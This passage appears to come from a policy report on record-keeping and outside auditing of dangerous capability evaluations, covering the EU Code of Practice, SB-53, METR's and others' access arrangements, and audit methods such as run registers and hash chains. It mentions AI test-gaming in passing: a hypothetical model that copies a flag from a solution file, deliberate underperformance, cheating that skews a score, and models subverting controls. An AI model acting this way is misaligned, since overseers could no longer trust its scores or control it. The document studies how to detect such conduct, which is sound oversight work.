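The rules on elicitation are firmer and require developers to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that a model underperforms, whether because of a weak setup or on purpose. At a minimum, developers must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers and the scaffolds and tools that the model's users are likely to have. An evaluation of Opus 4.5 that used only the CORE-Agent scaffold would probably have failed the requirement to match users' scaffolds and tools, since many of the model's users worked through Claude Code.

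The Code doesn't say how much effort it takes to match an attacker, but its rules on protecting models from theft describe one kind of attacker, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Ten people working 160 hours a month for three months would put in 4,800 hours, 80 times the 60 staff hours in M's elicitation log. They would spend only part of that time on elicitation, but M's evaluator would still struggle to argue that 60 hours matched their effort.

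Evaluation teams must also have enough time, computing power and engineering support, including help finding bugs and refusals that lower a score. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. METR had ten for its 2026 assessments of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The shorter period doesn't put Anthropic in breach, since the figure is an example and other teams also tested the models.

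A developer's report can look adequate without giving much detail. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies reported with the Code's elicitation rules. The evidence it noted included flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 scores in weapons tests. Such entries show that a company adjusted the budget, but not whether the adjustment was large enough.

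Appendix 3 applies only to the full risk assessment that developers carry out before release and after major changes. The lighter tests they can use at other points during development need not meet the appendix's standards.

### The report to the AI Office

Developers that sign the Code send the AI Office a report on each model, separate from the model report they publish. The report to the AI Office must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. It must also describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, how the scores compare across model versions and settings, and what access and resources the evaluation teams had.

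"All results" is a stronger phrase than anything in STREAM. Read strictly, it includes M's run 2, because a higher score under another setup is relevant to the risk. But the developer decides which results are relevant, and the Code doesn't require a list of every run, so a regulator who doesn't know about run 2 can't argue that it should have been included.

The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice stops a developer from showing only its best examples, and five samples are enough to reveal a common problem. If M refused in 30% of its attempts, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five would show a refusal:

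1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

Five random transcripts are likely to miss a rare problem. M copied the flag in 10 of its 400 attempts, and a random sample of five has only a 12% chance of including one of those. A reviewer would need about 100 transcripts for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples, and the Code sets no conditions for such a request. Developers must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, whether or not it is in the random sample.

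The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. In the interim report, the developer must justify releasing the model but can leave out the detailed account of the evaluations, so customers could be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees how it was tested.

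The public gets less information because developers publish a summary only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

### How long records last and who can demand them

Developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office can ask for it at any time. Ten years is much longer than a model usually remains in use, so the regulator could go back to an old evaluation after an accident.

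The ten-year rule covers a description of each evaluation but doesn't expressly cover the transcripts. An auditor in 2034 might read that M scored 23% with a ReAct scaffold and have no way to check whether refusals had counted as failures. The Code also tells developers to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, but they don't have to store these in one place and can compile them when the AI Office asks. It is hard to reconstruct years later why someone stopped a run unless the reason was written down that day.

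The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that following the Code is adequate for this purpose, though signing it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Developers that don't sign must show compliance by other means, and they still have to document their evaluations, because the Act itself requires a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results.

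The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. From August 2, 2026, it could demand information, require access to a model or order a recall, according to the timetable in Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). On that timetable, by December 2026 the Commission can demand the evaluation records of a new model such as Mythos 5.2, but can't yet enforce the rules for one released in early 2025.

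The AI Office's legal powers are of little use without people to read the records. The Code's drafters wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

California's SB-53, which took effect in January 2026, requires much less detail. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use. A developer may remove trade secrets and dangerous details from what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of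 up to $1 million per violation. SB-53 doesn't specify prompts, settings, graders or runs, so a developer could comply with a summary that gives little more than M's 23%.

### Coverage of six kinds of record

The table leaves out SB-53, which names none of the six, and the NIST draft, which NIST may still change.

| Record | The Network's guidance | Canadian advice | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt variants | Specific: every change, its reason and effect, and the settings discarded | Partial: the prompt used, but not the others tried | General: how the developer elicited the model, and scores across settings |
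| Sampling settings | Specific: temperature and related settings, reasoning effort, provider | Specific: temperature and any other setting that could affect the result | General: disclosure of settings is one example of evidence |
| Scaffold | Minimal: refers readers to other documents | General: more detail for complex systems | General: must match what attackers and users would have |
| Elicitation effort | Partial: what the evaluator tried, but not hours, cost or reason for stopping | None | Partial: time, computing power and staff available to the evaluators |
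| Grader disagreements | Partial: full logs of AI graders and a check against people; agreement statistics are optional | Partial: how far people checked the grader | Optional: agreement is one example of evidence |
| Aborted runs | Partial: a tag for each log, but no reason for stopping | None | Partial: all relevant results, but no list of runs |

The three documents are most specific about sampling settings, perhaps because software records them automatically and they reveal little sensitive information. They are least specific about aborted runs, although omitting a single run can change whether a model appears to be above or below a threshold. The Network's guidance asks evaluators to keep the full logs of AI graders, which would contain every verdict. But none of the documents asks evaluators to publish each grader's verdict on each item, which readers would need to recalculate a score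 without one of the graders.

### Can small evaluators afford this?

A nonprofit with three staff might reasonably object that this paperwork would use up its testing budget. If the requirements drove such groups out, only developers and governments would be left to test the most dangerous capabilities.

Some records cost much more than others. Standard software, such as UK AISI's Inspect, logs the settings and transcripts as the test runs. M's 400 attempts contain at most a billion tokens, or about four gigabytes of text, which costs very little to store. Writing down why a setup failed or why a run stopped takes a few minutes. Expert time is much more expensive, and marking 50 attack plans at half an hour each takes 25 hours. Transcripts that contain working attacks also need secure storage. An evaluator short of money therefore has a good reason to use fewer expert graders, but a poor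 reason to leave out the list of runs.

The EU Code requires developers to give outside evaluators adequate time, access and other resources. It also lets small and medium-sized developers put less detail in their reports to the AI Office. That concession is harder to justify for a small company with a very capable model, since the harm an attacker could do with the model doesn't depend on the company's size. Under another of the Code's principles, the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, which would call for a full report in such a case.

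The Network acknowledges that some evaluators will have to set priorities, but it leaves open which items should come first and whether running a test with less computing power counts as good practice. UK AISI summarises a partial answer from France's evaluation institute, which suggests that evaluators decide whom the test is for and what result would change that audience's next step, start with a light test, and report its limitations. If M scored 3% in a light test against a threshold of 40%, the evaluator could first check the transcripts for refusals and broken tools, try one better scaffold, and perhaps stop there. If M scored 35%, a different grader or a larger token budget could add the few points needed to change the decision, so the evaluator would need much fuller records to defend the result.

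## Who may inspect the records: METR at Anthropic and other arrangements

Full records are of little use if nobody outside the company can read them. Regulators can demand some of them, but most outside inspection still depends on private agreements between evaluators and developers. These agreements differ in what the evaluator may see and what it may publish.

METR wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under one such agreement. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a broader question than whether a model can do something dangerous. But anyone auditing a dangerous capability evaluation from the inside would need similar access.

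### What METR saw

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it.

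*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

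METR could see from the private records how close Anthropic's estimate of its research speedup from AI was to a factor of two, which readers of the public version could not have known. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, as Brinsa describes it, gave a central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

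Reviewers with access to the evidence can also find that it is weak. METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was a survey about model use, which had problems with its sample size, the detail of its questions and its framing.

### Judging a conclusion without the evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers speed up.

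METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions.

This information lets a reader decide how far to trust each conclusion. METR estimated from benchmarks that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader who disregards all the hidden evidence can still conclude that progress on these benchmarks has probably sped up, by an uncertain amount. The 80% figure is much harder to assess because outsiders cannot see some of the evidence METR used to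 weigh AI against other explanations, so a sceptical reader should treat it as METR's opinion.

Readers can't tell from the table how strong the hidden evidence was or which conclusion it supported. METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR also wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

A reviewer of M's evaluation could publish a similar table covering the transcripts, the elicitation log and the register of runs. For each, the table would show whether the reviewer had read it, whether the public could read it, and whether the conclusion that M is below 40% depended on it.

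Other disclosures help readers judge the assessment. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also warned that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

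Confidentiality also makes it harder for an evaluator to check its own work. METR (2026) uses six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved have access to information about non-public models, and they refer to the models by codename. This protects the developer's secrets but leaves fewer colleagues who can spot a mistake.

### Redaction, review and veto

METR has worked under several sets of terms. The table compares three from 2026.

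| METR's work | What METR received | The company's rights over the text | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, a version without safeguards, its reasoning traces and answers to a questionnaire | Review and approval | Nothing METR considered problematic; no conclusions |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto, or redaction of any part | Minor wording and clarifications, and feedback on method; no redactions |
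| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The second row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had a veto over that review but removed nothing. In the November assessment, METR could at least disclose the redactions, but Anthropic removed a great deal, probably because the assessment drew on far more secret material. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence.

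METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose time horizon depended heavily on how cheating was scored, under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of their review. METR thinks it is reasonable for developers to check for accidental leaks.

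But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to interpret the work as "robust formal oversight or accountability". Readers see only the reports that companies approve. If a developer let ten favourable reports through and blocked an eleventh, the public record would look the same as if the eleventh had never existed. This is the same problem as an unreported run, except that a whole evaluation is missing.

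Anthropic has since announced better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November, OpenAI signed agreements for staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay is most harmful when the report concerns a model that OpenAI is about to release, because outsiders may learn of a problem only after customers are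 using the model.

Transluce's part is closest to an audit of evaluation records. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Readers can use these explanations, like METR's table, to see what the evaluator could not examine and discount its findings accordingly.

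OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and the investigations but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise.

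### Reading, rerunning and checking for gaps

An auditor with access can do three kinds of check on M's reported score of 23%, and each finds different faults.

The auditor can read the transcripts from the reported run. These would show the ten attempts in which M copied the flag from a solution file, and any refusals or broken tools.

The auditor can also rerun part of the test. One new attempt at each of the 40 exercises would take a tenth of the resources of the original run. M solves eight exercises every time and 12 about one time in ten, so the auditor should expect 8 + 12 × 0.1 = 9.2 successes, with a 97% chance of getting between 8 and 11 (a score of 20% to 27.5%). A result in that range would support the reported score and show that the evaluator had not made up the results. But if the solution file were still there, M would probably copy the flag again, so the rerun would repeat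 that error instead of exposing it.

Rerunning an evaluation also requires the same version of the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators need to keep access to that version after the developer updates the model.

Neither reading nor rerunning would reveal run 2, which the project lead stopped when M had reached 34%. To find it, the auditor has to check whether the records are complete by looking for each computer job in the register of runs. Starting from the register instead would miss run 2, because every line in the register has a matching job.

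Suppose that 10% of the jobs that used M's hacking exercises are missing from the register. An auditor who picks 22 of those jobs at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one gap:

1 − 0.9²² = 0.90

Financial auditors use the same method to look for unrecorded transactions, tracing delivery notes to a company's accounts. The method depends on a list of jobs that the evaluator could not edit, such as an outside cloud company's bills. Without such a list, interviews can help, because the person who stopped run 2 knows it existed.

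Deleting a line later is easier to detect. A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Each line of the register can include a code calculated from that line and the code before it:

hₙ = H(lineₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If the evaluator sends the newest code to an outsider every day, nobody can remove or rewrite an old log entry without causing a mismatch. This does not reveal runs that were never logged. Logs must also be stored where the tested model cannot alter them.

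### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Applied to an evaluation like M's, the levels would mean roughly this:

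| Level | What the audit provides | Records the auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, mainly about one system | Settings and transcripts that the company supplies; results of the auditor's own tests |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | Also the elicitation log, each grader's verdicts and the register of runs, with interviews to check them |
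| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Also the original computer logs, to check the register for gaps |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | Also evidence that no run took place outside the logged systems |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. So even under their near-term goal, an auditor could not be sure of catching a developer that deliberately hid a run. METR's work at Anthropic covered much more information than a normal test, but Anthropic still chose which of METR's requests to grant.

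The paper also proposes that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire when those conditions change. For M, a finding might expire when the developer changes the safeguards or a much better scaffold appears. Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing. The paper does address the danger of companies shopping for friendly auditors, by proposing standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

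Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that talk of auditing is premature because companies make few structured, standard claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public. Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that much of this evidence is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret.

The disagreement matters less for M's score than for a developer's overall judgment about risk. One auditor can confirm or reject the claim that M solved 23% of these tasks under these settings. Whether the risk is low depends on how somebody weighs mixed evidence, so a single confidential reader is a poor substitute for many public ones. METR's assessment of Anthropic was closer to a judgment about overall risk than to a check of a score.

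### Access levels for capability tests

Charnock and colleagues, writing specifically about dangerous capability evaluations, distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it. Outside evaluators have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

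They then define three access levels (ALs), which they think match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code. The last column shows what each level might let an auditor of M check.

| Level | Model access and information | Suggested use | Records the auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only ("black-box"); minimal information | Minor updates or low-risk models | Transcripts, settings and verdicts from the auditor's own runs |
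| AL2 | Some internal data ("grey-box"); substantial information | Significant jumps in capability | Also the developer's prompts, scaffold, safeguards and test results |
| AL3 | Full access, including further training ("white-box"); comprehensive information | Step-changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the test | Also the full elicitation history and run register; whether further training raises the score |

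The internal data at AL2 can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can read a 10% chance of the right answer directly instead of estimating it from 100 attempts. Log-probabilities would help less with M's hacking exercises, because success depends on a long series of actions.

More access also carries risks. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of which files each evaluator opened. These measures seem practical for M's run register, which is short and contains no attack instructions.

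The levels combine model access and information, which do not always go together. METR had extensive information at Anthropic but no access to the unreleased models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it had good access to the model but could not examine OpenAI's internal systems in depth. Neither case fits neatly into one level, so an evaluator should report its model access, information and time separately, even if it also gives a level.

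### AEF-1 in practice

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, the standard requires that evaluators have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", which leaves evaluators to decide what is sufficient.

SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published how it applies the standard. It asks developers for model versions without safety filters or safety training, discloses which versions it received, and says in its public report if the access was inadequate. It also discloses any funding, never accepts funding that depends on the results, and keeps control of the methods and analysis.

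Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they cannot remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. This rule protects readers much better than the terms of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol work, under which only an informal understanding protected the conclusions.

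SecureBio reports only overall statistics, so that developers cannot identify particular tasks and tune their models to them. Outside readers therefore don't get the question-by-question verdicts they would need to recalculate a score. Publishing the verdicts under random question numbers would help hide the tasks, but a developer that hosted the test could try to match the verdicts to answers in its own logs. An auditor bound by confidentiality could receive the verdicts instead.

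### Auditor commitments to the White House

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", as Anthropic put it. The commitments are voluntary.

The wording of the pledge doesn't settle which records an auditor may read, whether the auditor can publish without approval, or what makes an auditor independent. A short review of documents the company selected might satisfy the pledge, as would METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic.

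OpenAI presents its November pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The pilot covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so a company may be able to meet the accord without showing an auditor the records of any dangerous capability evaluation.
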